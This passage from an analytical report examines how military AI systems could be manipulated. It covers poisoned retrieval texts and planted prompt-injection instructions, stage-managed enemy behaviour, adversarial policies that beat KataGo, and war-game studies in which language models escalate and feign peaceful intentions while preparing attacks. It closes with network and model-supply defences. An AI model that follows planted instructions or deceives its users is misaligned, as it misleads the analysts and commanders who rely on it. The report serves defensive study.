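The enemy can do this without knowing anything about the network, but it does need to guess the question. Wei Zou and colleagues tested the method in a 2024 paper, PoisonedRAG. They added five false passages per question to public collections of millions of texts, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. These were civilian models answering general-knowledge questions, and the attacker knew each question in advance. A military analyst's questions are harder to predict word for word, though many of their subjects are obvious. An analyst may also have only a dozen reports on a particular village, so the false passages may have less genuine text to compete with.

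A planted passage can also carry an instruction, as in the earlier prompt injection example of a leaflet and a missing bridge. AgentDojo, a test published in 2024 by researchers led by a team at ETH Zurich, measures how often this works on models that handle simulated email, banking and travel bookings. The planted instructions succeeded in under 25 per cent of cases against the best-performing models, and in about 8 per cent when a second program screened the text. The tasks were civilian and the models are now old, and developers have since trained newer models to resist such instructions. No public measurement seems to exist for an intelligence system on a classified network.

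Even a low success rate could be enough, because planting text takes little effort. If each document had an independent 8 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81 per cent. Like RAND's video frames, however, the attempts are not really independent. A screening program that detects one planted instruction will probably detect its copies, so the enemy would have to vary them.

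The damage also depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only writes summaries, a planted instruction misleads the people who read them. If it can also edit a shared database, it could add false information that other analysts would then read.

### Many articles from one source

False articles can mislead a model without hidden instructions, by appearing to confirm one another. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a bridge has been destroyed, so the odds are 1 to 4. Each report of its destruction is three times as likely to appear if the bridge has been destroyed as if it has not. One report changes the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 per cent. Ten independent reports multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which makes the destruction practically certain. But if one person wrote all ten, they count as only one report, and the probability is still 43 per cent.

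Analysts have always had to watch for a single claim repeated so that it looks like several independent reports. Language models make this repetition harder to detect, because they can rewrite one claim in hundreds of styles and languages, and software that looks for copied sentences won't connect the versions. A model that summarises the articles may report that "several sources" agree.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they had repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time.

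Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller problem in an August 2025 study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. About 5 per cent of the chatbot answers they collected repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites. These references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. NewsGuard had built its tests around claims it already knew the network was spreading, which probably explains much of the difference.

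Both studies tested public chatbots, most of which can search the live web. The finding about thinly covered subjects is more worrying for intelligence work, because analysts often ask about minor commanders, remote roads and small towns that few journalists visit. An enemy could fill these gaps in coverage with far fewer than 3.6 million articles.

A model on an isolated network searches material that staff have imported, instead of the live web. The import delay gives staff time to remove articles from known false sites before they reach an analyst, but it also delays corrections. If a newspaper withdraws a false story the next morning, the original stays in the isolated collection until somebody imports the correction and links it to the story.

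## Are military logistics systems isolated at all?

Most military logistics systems are not isolated, because supply staff work with airlines, shipping lines, factories and ports that have no access to classified networks. *Vulnerabilities in Weapons Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2021), by Bruce Schneier and Tarah Wheeler, describes a 2017 conference hosted by US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world. When Schneier, a security researcher, learned there that the command's computerised logistics systems were mostly unclassified and on the internet, he said that anyone who expected them to work normally in wartime was fooling themselves. Schneier and Wheeler accept that the military may need these connections to companies like FedEx in peacetime or against insurgents, but they call the arrangement "dangerously complacent" for a conflict with China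 or Russia.

### Why the connections stay open

The US military doesn't have enough ships and aircraft for a large war. In *Statement of General Randall Reed* (Reed, 2026), written evidence to the Senate in March, the head of Transportation Command calls commercial carriers the command's "Fourth Component". Twenty-nine airlines have agreed to provide aircraft in an emergency. Under a similar agreement, shipping lines would provide over 95 per cent of the sea capacity for resupplying forces with dry cargo in wartime. Civilian railways, ports and airports would handle most of the troops and equipment in a rapid mobilisation, according to The Cipher Brief's *By Land, Sea, and Air, U.S. Military Faces Cyber Threats to Mobility*.

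When a replacement pump travels from an American factory to a base in Poland, the manufacturer confirms the order, a haulage company books a collection, a port assigns a container, a shipping line sends a cargo list, and a Polish railway schedules the last leg. Each uses its own commercial network, which also serves civilian customers. Moving this traffic onto SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, would mean vetting clerks and installing guarded terminals at every company involved.

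In 2013 the head of US Transportation Command estimated that over 90 per cent of the Pentagon's deployment and distribution transactions ran on unclassified systems. No newer figure seems to be public.

Military supply needs more network connections in wartime, whereas the case for isolation depends on armed forces cutting them. The Senate Armed Services Committee pointed out in *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors* that some airlines in the reserve programme do little or no work for the military until a crisis. When the command calls them up, it starts to depend on booking and maintenance systems that it has never guarded.

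### What has changed since 2017

The Pentagon has tightened its rules for suppliers while adding connections to those suppliers. General Stephen Lyons, who led US Transportation Command (USTRANSCOM) from 2018 to 2021, told senators that he could not inspect suppliers' cybersecurity himself. The command imposed stricter terms on its contractors instead, according to ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Stephen Lyons USTRANSCOM Addresses Cyber Vulnerabilities via Contract Policy*. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has also been phasing in CMMC, a scheme that requires contractors to show that they meet security standards.

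The command is building a new system to combine transport and payment data for more than 100,000 users, due to be fully operational by fiscal year 2030. Its open design should let the command add partners quickly. Reed writes that the command is still developing networks with allies and industry, so Schneier's 2017 description broadly holds. But commanders now plan for attacks on these networks. Reed told DefenseScoop that he expects enemies to contest the command's information as well as its ships and aircraft.

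*Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* (Alhajjar, 2022) could list only a few American examples of AI in logistics, such as Air Force software that tracked when planes needed maintenance and an Army system that analysed shipping requests. The command now uses models to help manage fuel, draw up budgets and predict demand for transport, and Reed's statement also mentions chatbots and language models that search documents. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical staff working with the command's operators during the war with Iran prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots. Any such bot that reads messages from carriers is exposed to prompt injection, because anyone who breaks into a carrier's systems can write those messages.

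Reed warned in September that enemies could use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead supply staff into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). He cited no case of this happening.

### Twenty break-ins, two of them known to the command

The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2014 *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* is still the fullest public count of break-ins at military carriers. It found about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events aimed at the command's contractors in the year beginning June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by advanced persistent threats, the skilled groups that states usually back. The inquiry attributed all 20 to China and found that the command had known of two.

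Those 20 intrusions came from two searches. The committee asked 11 contractors about intrusions in the first half of 2013. Eight knew of none, which doesn't prove they had none. The other three reported 32, and such groups carried out 11 of them. The command knew of one of those 11 intrusions. The FBI and Pentagon agencies knew of at least nine more by such groups, and the command knew of one of those.

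Much of the problem was that nobody had agreed what to report. More than 80 companies were contractually required to report intrusions, but only into networks that held military data at the time. None of the contractors the committee asked interpreted the clause as the command had intended, and by August 2013 the command had received two reports under it. The FBI often didn't realise that a victim was one of the command's contractors. The command first gave it a list of them in January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over.

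The intruders took emails, passwords and source code from one contractor between 2008 and 2010, and flight details from a reserve airline in 2010. In 2012 they got into several systems aboard a commercial ship that the command had hired. These cases involve stolen data and compromised computers, with no sign of falsified supply records. But the Pentagon has noted that stealing information requires similar access and skills to those needed to attack a network. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 2013 that in a full-scale war data would probably be corrupted, and food and ammunition might not arrive when or where troops needed them.

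Congress responded by requiring critical contractors to report successful intrusions. No comparable public count exists for a later year, so it is hard to tell how much the rule has helped.

### The search for shipments to Ukraine

Russian military intelligence has targeted shipping records. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*, which agencies in 11 countries issued jointly in May 2025, describes a campaign by Russia's Unit 26165 against dozens of organisations in 13 countries, including companies that carry aid to Ukraine by air, sea and rail.

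The hackers used ordinary methods, such as guessing passwords and emailing links to fake login pages. Once inside, they looked for accounts with access to shipping data, which included each shipment's sender, recipient, route, contents and container numbers, and the number of the train, ship or plane. They also changed mailbox settings so they could keep collecting email, and left long gaps between collections, which helped them stay unnoticed.

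The unit probably also watched the shipments pass. It tried to get into internet-connected cameras, including some near border crossings and railway stations. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81 per cent of the attempts were in Ukraine and about 10 per cent in Romania.

The advisory describes espionage and reports no altered cargo data. Still, someone who has read thousands of genuine entries knows what a believable false one looks like. The hackers might have needed further access to change records, since an account that can read them can't always edit them.

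### Cases from 2026

In late November 2026, news broke that hackers had got into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud computing platform. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, report that the breach could jeopardise a large amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data. The intrusion came to light during upgrade work, according to iTnews' *Hackers breach US Air Force's flagship computing platform* (2026). Associated Press' *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) adds that the breach affected no mission-critical or classified systems. That is some evidence that isolation works, but most logistics data doesn't have that protection.

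A civilian case from the spring more closely resembles falsified stock records. Lyngaas, a CNN reporter, wrote that hackers had broken into gauges that monitor fuel tanks at petrol stations in several American states. The gauges were online with no password. In some cases the hackers changed the displayed readings, though not the amount of fuel in the tanks. US officials suspect Iran. If a program ordered fuel based on such a gauge, a falsely high reading would make it order too late.

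In late August, freezers failed at at least six grocery stores on American military bases. At Fort Huachuca in Arizona, the freezers went into defrost mode overnight and the food spoiled. The Pentagon is treating the failures as suspected cyberattacks. DiMolfetta (2026) reports suspicions that nobody has fully confirmed in *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers*. Parry (2026) stresses in *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* that investigators have not publicly established the cause or named a culprit.

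The freezer failures also show how sabotage could affect a forecast without anyone altering a database. The store at Fort Irwin in California placed emergency food orders after its refrigeration failed. A forecasting model later trained on that week's orders would treat the surge as real demand unless staff marked it as exceptional. Nothing suggests that this happened, or that the stores use such a model.

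China may also have footholds in transport, energy and water networks that are meant to lie dormant until a crisis. FDD (2026), an American policy institute, described them in testimony to a House committee in April. US intelligence officials believe one aim is to disrupt military logistics.

None of these intrusions is known to have manipulated an AI system. The older ones happened before AI was common in logistics, and the 2026 investigations are unfinished. Attackers may also find it easier to disrupt a system than to manipulate it. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program and shut down much of the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers.

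### What maintenance models learn from

PANDA, the US Air Force's predictive maintenance system, uses readings from sensors on aircraft and the records that mechanics write when they inspect or replace a part. The American company C3 AI supplies the software, and in May 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on the company's contract to $450 million.

To train a model of this kind, engineers turn each part's history into many examples. One example might describe a fuel pump after 900 flying hours by its age, recent vibration and past repairs, with a label stating whether it failed in the next 50 hours. The model learns to estimate the chance of failure from the description, and maintenance staff weigh that chance against the costs. If an unexpected failure costs ten times as much as an early replacement, it is worth replacing the pump when the chance of failure is above 10 per cent.

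Suppose pumps of a certain age and condition fail 12 per cent of the time, so crews should replace them. An intruder changes half of the "failed" entries in the maintenance records to "routine replacement". A model trained on the altered records estimates a failure rate of 6 per cent, and crews leave the pumps in place. A mechanic who often picked the wrong code from a menu would cause the same error by accident.

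Pump failures eventually expose the mistake, but slowly. The model predicts three failures among 50 of these pumps, and about six occur. Even if the true rate were the predicted 6 per cent, six or more would fail by chance about one time in 13, so one batch wouldn't prove that anything was wrong.

There seem to be no independent public figures for how many failures PANDA has prevented. In December 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and didn't consistently track its results. An air force that doesn't know how accurate its forecasts normally are would struggle to notice if someone made them worse.

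### A tenth missing from the records

Demand forecasts learn from records of how much units have used. A depot's software estimates average daily demand and how much it varies, then orders more when stock falls to a set level, the reorder point:

R = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is the average daily demand, σ is its standard deviation (how much it varies from day to day), and L is the number of days resupply takes. The first term covers average demand while the depot waits for resupply. The second is a safety margin, scaled by z. The margin grows only with √L because busy and quiet days partly cancel out.

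Suppose demand averages 100 units a day with a standard deviation of 20, and resupply takes 10 days. Average use during the wait is 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 20 × √10, or about 63. If the depot accepts a 5 per cent chance of running out before the delivery arrives, z is 1.645 and the reorder point is about 1,104 units.

An intruder now reduces every figure for reported use by a tenth. The software sees an average of 90 and a standard deviation of 18, so it calculates

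R = 90 × 10 + 1.645 × 18 × √10 ≈ 994

Real demand during the wait still averages 1,000, so the depot orders when it has slightly less than it will probably need. Its chance of running out rises from 5 per cent to about 54 per cent.

This assumes that the depot's stock count is accurate. Many systems calculate stock by subtracting reported use from the previous total, so the same false figures would inflate the recorded stock by another 10 units every day. If the depot starts with 2,000 units, its records show 994 after about 11 days, but only about 880 are left. The chance of running out is then about 97 per cent.

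A physical count of the shelf would expose the false stock total if it came soon enough. After a week, the records would be about 70 units too high, and staff who investigated could still correct the order. A monthly count would come too late, because the shelf would probably run out around day 20, about a day before the delivery arrived.

If the intruder changed only the usage history that the forecasting software reads, the stock total would still be correct, so staff would find nothing wrong by checking it against the shelf. They would have to calculate actual use by adding deliveries to the opening count and subtracting the closing count. Over 30 days this comes to about 3,000 units, compared with 2,700 in the forecasting software's records. The count also has to be independent of whatever the intruder altered. At the petrol stations, for example, staff could have found the true fuel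 level with a dipstick, but not by rereading the display.

Connections to other organisations can help reveal tampering, because the manufacturer, the carrier and the receiving unit each keep their own record of a delivery. If an intruder alters one record, it will no longer match the others, and someone who compares them can spot the change as long as the systems don't all copy from the same source.

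Requests from troops provide another check, because a unit that runs short asks for more, whatever the forecast predicted. The command's plans could weaken this check. Reed's statement describes a move from a "pull" system, in which units ask for what they need, to a predictive "push" system that sends supplies before requests arrive. Under a push system, troops may not report a shortage until they notice that an expected delivery was too small, which adds days before anyone questions the forecast.

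## Can simulations and war games be manipulated from outside?

Isolation protects simulation better than it protects the other support functions, because a simulator can run without live information. A drone needs a picture of the ground below it, and a depot needs this week's consumption figures. But staff can load a simulator with maps, unit lists and weapon data, then run it for months on a computer in a locked room. An enemy can still influence the results from outside by staging behaviour that the other side then uses to model it. Commercial language models and errors in the simulator can also produce bad plans, usually with no enemy involved.

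### Training people, training AI and comparing plans

War games have long been used to train people, and AI can now play the opponent. The US Marine Corps scheduled an online tournament from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027 in which service members, civilian officials and contractors play against an AI commander. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the company Strategy Robot developed the AI commander, which adjusts its strategy during a game instead of following a script. Afterwards, players can discuss their decisions with a language model.

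Simulators also train AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to reach a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent can play millions of games while an algorithm adjusts its parameters to favour the moves that led to wins. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a project called GhostPlay, backed by a German military research centre, that simulates air defence against attacks such as drone swarms, with AI on both sides.

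Planning staffs use simulations to compare plans. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* describes the first use of WarMatrix, a system that adds AI to the service's existing simulation models, in a two-week war game that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part, and people still judged the outcomes. The Air Force wants AI to do more, and in November 2025 it asked companies for agents that could represent "every entity" in a game. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a year later Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said it planned to use the same AI tools for both the American side and the enemy.

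The Pentagon's best-known project of this kind is Thunderforge, in which language-model agents criticise draft plans and look for weaknesses. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that Scale AI had won the contract, with software from Anduril and Microsoft, and that the US military's Indo-Pacific and European commands would get the system first. The Indo-Pacific command tested parts of it in an exercise in June 2025.

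Both commands were using Thunderforge by October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which also repeats a claim that AI helped planning teams finish their analysis 36 per cent faster. This is weak evidence because the item summarises material promoting a Scale AI book and doesn't name the organisation that ran the test. The same figure appears in the headline of Scale AI's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. No public source seems to show how much planners at either command rely on the system.

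An enemy can't query an isolated simulator or show it a decoy halfway through a run. To change a result, the enemy would have to break into the network or corrupt the data before staff load it. Connecting the simulator to other systems weakens this protection. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that Thunderforge will eventually query internal databases. The plans it produces could then depend on records as outdated as the one that marked the Minab school as military.

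### An enemy that knows it is being watched

A simulated enemy needs rules for how it behaves, and planners base these partly on what the real enemy has done. Suppose they are choosing between two ways to destroy an enemy's missile launchers. Plan A strikes the launchers' base immediately. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the launchers are slow to leave and 20 per cent if they leave quickly. Plan B searches for the launchers after they have left and succeeds 50 per cent of the time in either case. If p is the chance that the launchers leave slowly, plan A is better when

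0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.5

which means when p is above 0.5.

The planners have watched 12 enemy exercises, and the launchers left slowly in nine of them. The planners therefore set p, the probability of a slow departure, to 0.75, and the simulator gives plan A a 65 per cent chance of success. But the enemy knew that satellites were watching and told its crews to leave slowly. In the war the launchers leave quickly, and plan A's real chance of success is 20 per cent.

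Running the simulation more times would not reveal the mistake, because every run would use the same false value of p. After 10,000 runs, the random error in the 65 per cent figure is only about half a percentage point, so the result looks very precise.

Staged behaviour has worked in a real war. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence took the final build-up for another exercise. But staging is risky, because crews who practise leaving slowly may do the same in a real war, and intercepted orders or a defector could expose the act. There seems to be no public case of an enemy misleading a war-game model in this way.

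Planners are most exposed to manipulation when they have few sources that the adversary doesn't control. At the event Losey covered, retired American general David Deptula pointed out that China has not recently fought a major regional war that the United States could observe. Models of Chinese commanders must therefore rely heavily on exercises, military writings and official statements, and the Chinese government controls much of what outsiders see of these.

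### Beating a superhuman Go program

An enemy could also look for behaviour that a trained agent handles badly. The best evidence that such weaknesses exist comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches through possible continuations.

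The attackers could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they couldn't see its parameters. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could make only legal moves.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

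They repeated the training against the repaired program and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against the original KataGo, at a search setting that already makes KataGo much stronger than any human. Amateurs beat the adversary because it otherwise plays badly.

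The attack could be carried out without access to KataGo's network. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Playing on a public server without a computer's help, the researcher won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran. The adversary itself was less effective against other superhuman programs, winning 6.1 per cent of games against one and 3.5 per cent against another.

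KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. Some of the same researchers tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). One was nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, the design that language models use. The table compares the results with the original attack. Search steps measure how far the defending program looks ahead before each move.

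| Defending program | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
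| Nine rounds of training, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on but failed against at least one new attacker. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring trick, which people easily learn to avoid. The defences did increase the resources an attack needed, and more search usually helped the defender. The newly trained attacker in the table won 81 per cent of games against a shallow search but 4 per cent against a deeper one.

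### How far Go resembles a war

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be easy to defend because the programs are far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and everyone knew what the ring attack looked like. They expect that if defences fail in Go, more open-ended tasks will be even harder to defend. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

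Isolation would have hindered this attack. The ring adversary needed a fixed copy of KataGo to practise against, and its training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or about three weeks on a hundred. A state could easily afford the processors, but it would also need a copy of the military agent or one very like it. Game records could also help an attacker, since the Go expert learned the trick from them. The Marine Corps tournament should produce four months of games between people and one AI opponent, and the records would be worth protecting.

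A military agent trains in a simulator that only approximates the battlefield, unlike a Go program, which plays on the same board in training and in a real match. A trick that works in the simulator may therefore fail outside it. An enemy gains little by beating an agent that never leaves the simulator. The danger is greater if an armed force uses the trained agent to direct real air defences, because enemy drones could then fly in whatever pattern confuses it.

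A flawed AI opponent can harm training even if no enemy has tampered with it. Marines who find a trick that always beats the AI may keep practising it and learn something useless against human commanders. Ordinary test games may not reveal such a weakness. In experiments on a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each result came from a single training run.

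### Plans that exploit the simulator

A planning program can exploit a simulator's mistakes much as the first Go adversary exploited the scoring rules. If an error in the simulator lets tanks cross a swamp at full speed, a program searching for the fastest route will send them through the swamp. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used this tendency in its Gamebreaker programme, launched in 2020. The programme had AI look for imbalances and exploitable rules in war games such as the commercial title Command: Modern Operations. Wood and colleagues describe the aim as finding unconventional strategies that human commanders might overlook.

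Searching through more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose every plan has a 50 per cent chance of success, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will be about 65 per cent on average if planners test ten plans, and about 82 per cent if they test 1,000. The plan they pick still has a 50 per cent chance, and it ranks first only because it has the largest overestimate. Real plans differ in quality, so a wider search also finds better ones, but the winner will still tend to look better than it is.

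This matters for systems such as Thunderforge, because Scale AI advertises the ability to test more plans. *Media Monitor* reports that AI agents can build a scenario in hours that used to take specialists weeks. Wood and colleagues point out that strategies learned over millions of games can be impossible to explain, so staff may also struggle to tell a brilliant plan from one that exploits an error. *IFPV* (2026), which proposes its own planning system, warns that language models used to check plans may judge only whether a plan reads plausibly unless they are closely tied to a detailed simulator.

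### Language models as commanders

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played national leaders in war games. All five escalated conflicts, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, although nobody had told them to deceive. They never made concessions or withdrew, even when they were losing. Deadlines changed the results. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Each of these figures comes from only a few games.

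The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American policy institute, and Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. It gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, in versions with different countries and wording, and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but some threatened to use them in more than a fifth of their answers.

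All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also threatened or used nuclear weapons more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues point out that the difference isn't necessarily an error, since countries have different nuclear policies.

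The language used can change a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models to advise a fictional country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no such effect because they launched in nearly every condition.

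None of these studies tested the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, or a model set up for military planning. Jensen and colleagues warn that instructions, documents and software tools can change a model's behaviour, so armed forces have to test the complete system they intend to use.

### Unreliable or manipulated?

In these war-game studies, the models' answers varied by chance and with the wording, country or language, without any enemy interference. This variation makes the answers unreliable but doesn't show that anyone could control them.

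An enemy could still exploit these tendencies by studying the public models underneath Pentagon tools, a risk Elbaum (2026) also describes in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. For example, it could play thousands of crises against a public model and learn that the model rarely backs down, which might help it predict, but not change, the advice American planners receive.

An enemy that wants to change the model's advice has to influence what the model reads. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion. An enemy that knew this could fill its public statements with threats and hope that staff include them in the war game. Nobody seems to have tested this on a military system.

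Agents have successfully manipulated other agents in a civilian simulation. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) put language-model agents in a simulated New York, where hostile agents tried to persuade others to go the wrong way. The most common failure was confusion over conflicting advice, and 93.5 per cent of the agents in those episodes were susceptible to manipulation. In an isolated war game, however, the same armed force runs every agent, so a real enemy has no direct way to send them messages.

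Asking a model the same question many times shows whether its answers vary by chance, but it doesn't reveal staged evidence, which pushes every answer in the same direction. A backdoor planted before delivery would also push every answer the same way if the scenario contained its trigger. Consistent results therefore don't show that a simulation is free from manipulation.

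## Which defences work inside an isolated network, and which does isolation weaken?

Controls on which files enter a network, and checks on whether anyone has changed them, work well inside an isolated network. Isolation weakens defences that rely on outsiders, such as quick updates, a supplier's monitoring and independent testing. An enemy who stages what the sensors detect gets past most defences of both kinds.

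The case for isolation depends on three assumptions: that the enemy stays outside the network, that the model was clean when it arrived, and that its inputs show what is really there. Most defences support only one of these assumptions, so an armed force needs several.

### Guarding the boundary

A one-way transfer device, or data diode, lets data cross in a single direction. The sending side has a light source, the receiving side has a light sensor, and an optical fibre joins them. Nothing on the receiving side can produce light, so no software fault or stolen password can send data back through the device. The receiver also can't report that a block of data went missing, so the sending software transmits everything several times. If one block in 1,000 goes missing at random, sending each block three times cuts the chance of losing it to one in a billion.

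A one-way device stops different attacks depending on which direction it lets data travel. A helicopter base could use an outward-facing device to send vibration readings to a forecasting centre while blocking anything from coming back. An intelligence network needs to receive documents, so its device faces inwards, which prevents theft through the link but lets false documents in.

No public study seems to measure how many attacks data diodes have stopped. All 17 toolkits in ESET's survey of attacks on air-gapped networks travelled on USB drives, which suggests that a diode achieves little if staff also carry drives past it.

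Content filters check data that crosses the isolated network's boundary. Weaker filters look for known malware. Stronger ones rebuild each file. They open a document on a sealed-off computer, copy its text and pictures into a new document, and leave out the scripts and hidden fields. This also works against unknown malware, because the filter doesn't have to recognise what it leaves out. Rebuilding a picture at a slightly different size can spoil an attack that depends on exact pixels, although an attacker who expects the resizing can design a picture that survives it.

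A filter that rebuilds files doesn't change their meaning, so if a leaflet contains a visible instruction for a language model, the filter copies it into the new file. A filter that keeps only text a person could see would at least remove instructions in white type on a white page.

Data leaving the network causes a different problem. In NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. A summary of a secret report is then secret, and somebody has to review it before it can go to a less secret network. Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, reports that the US Air Force wants to automate more of this work. Its AI strategy prioritises automated multi-level security, in which one system holds data of several classifications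 and shows each user only what that user may see. Automation should reduce delays, but a faulty rule would mishandle every record of a certain kind, not just the few that a tired clerk would.

The usual controls on USB drives are to register approved ones, scan them at a separate station and disable the ports on all other computers. Japan's army had rules on registration and scanning, and its staff broke both in an emergency. Staff would find it harder to get around a disabled port than to ignore a rule. None of these controls stops an insider with permission to move files, or malware that the scanner doesn't recognise.

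### Checking a model before it enters

A digital signature proves that a file has not changed since the holder of a private key signed it, but it is no evidence that the file was clean when it was signed.

The best-known example is an attack on ordinary software. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into the American company SolarWinds by September 2019. In early 2020 they added malicious code to an update for its network-management program before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including several US government departments. Because the signature was genuine, the update would have passed a signature check.

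The same limit applies to AI. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (March 2026) warns that hashes and signatures only check a file against its source, so they don't cover changes made before publication. Agencies from eight countries, including the NSA, issued the guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) describes as an expanded version of earlier guidance.

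Records of origin reach further back than a signature on the finished file. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed log of every change to a dataset, which staff can add to but not edit. One common design links the entries by hashes:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, and H is the hash function. If somebody alters the third of 100 entries, the third hash and every later one change. Anyone who kept a copy of the hundredth hash can detect the alteration. The agencies also want whoever revises the data to sign the revision.

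Such a log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If investigators learn that a satellite company delivered doctored pictures in May, they can look up which datasets contain those pictures and which models were trained on them. But a log can't show that an entry was false from the start. It would have shown when somebody last checked the record of the Minab school, but not that the record was wrong.

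The agencies also suggest asking model suppliers to certify that they know of no compromised data in their training sets. A developer who had missed 250 poisoned documents could honestly sign that certificate.

NCSC-NZ and its partners advise keeping outside data on a separate, isolated machine and scanning it there before import. The same precaution makes sense for models, because in some common formats a saved model contains instructions that the computer runs as soon as it loads the file. An attacker can attach ordinary malware to such a file. In 2025, researchers found that malicious model files were still getting past the security checks on a popular sharing site. Safer formats store only the model's parameters, which are just numbers. The guidance says these formats rarely have significant downsides, so using them is one of the least burdensome defences available.

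Attackers can also hide malware in a model's parameters. Changing the last binary digit of a parameter barely affects the model's output, and a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 7 billion hidden digits, or 875 megabytes. Antivirus software may not scan the parameters. If the file holds only numbers, however, the attacker needs another program on the network to extract and run the malware. Removing or adjusting some parameters can scramble the hidden code, but this often makes the model perform somewhat worse.

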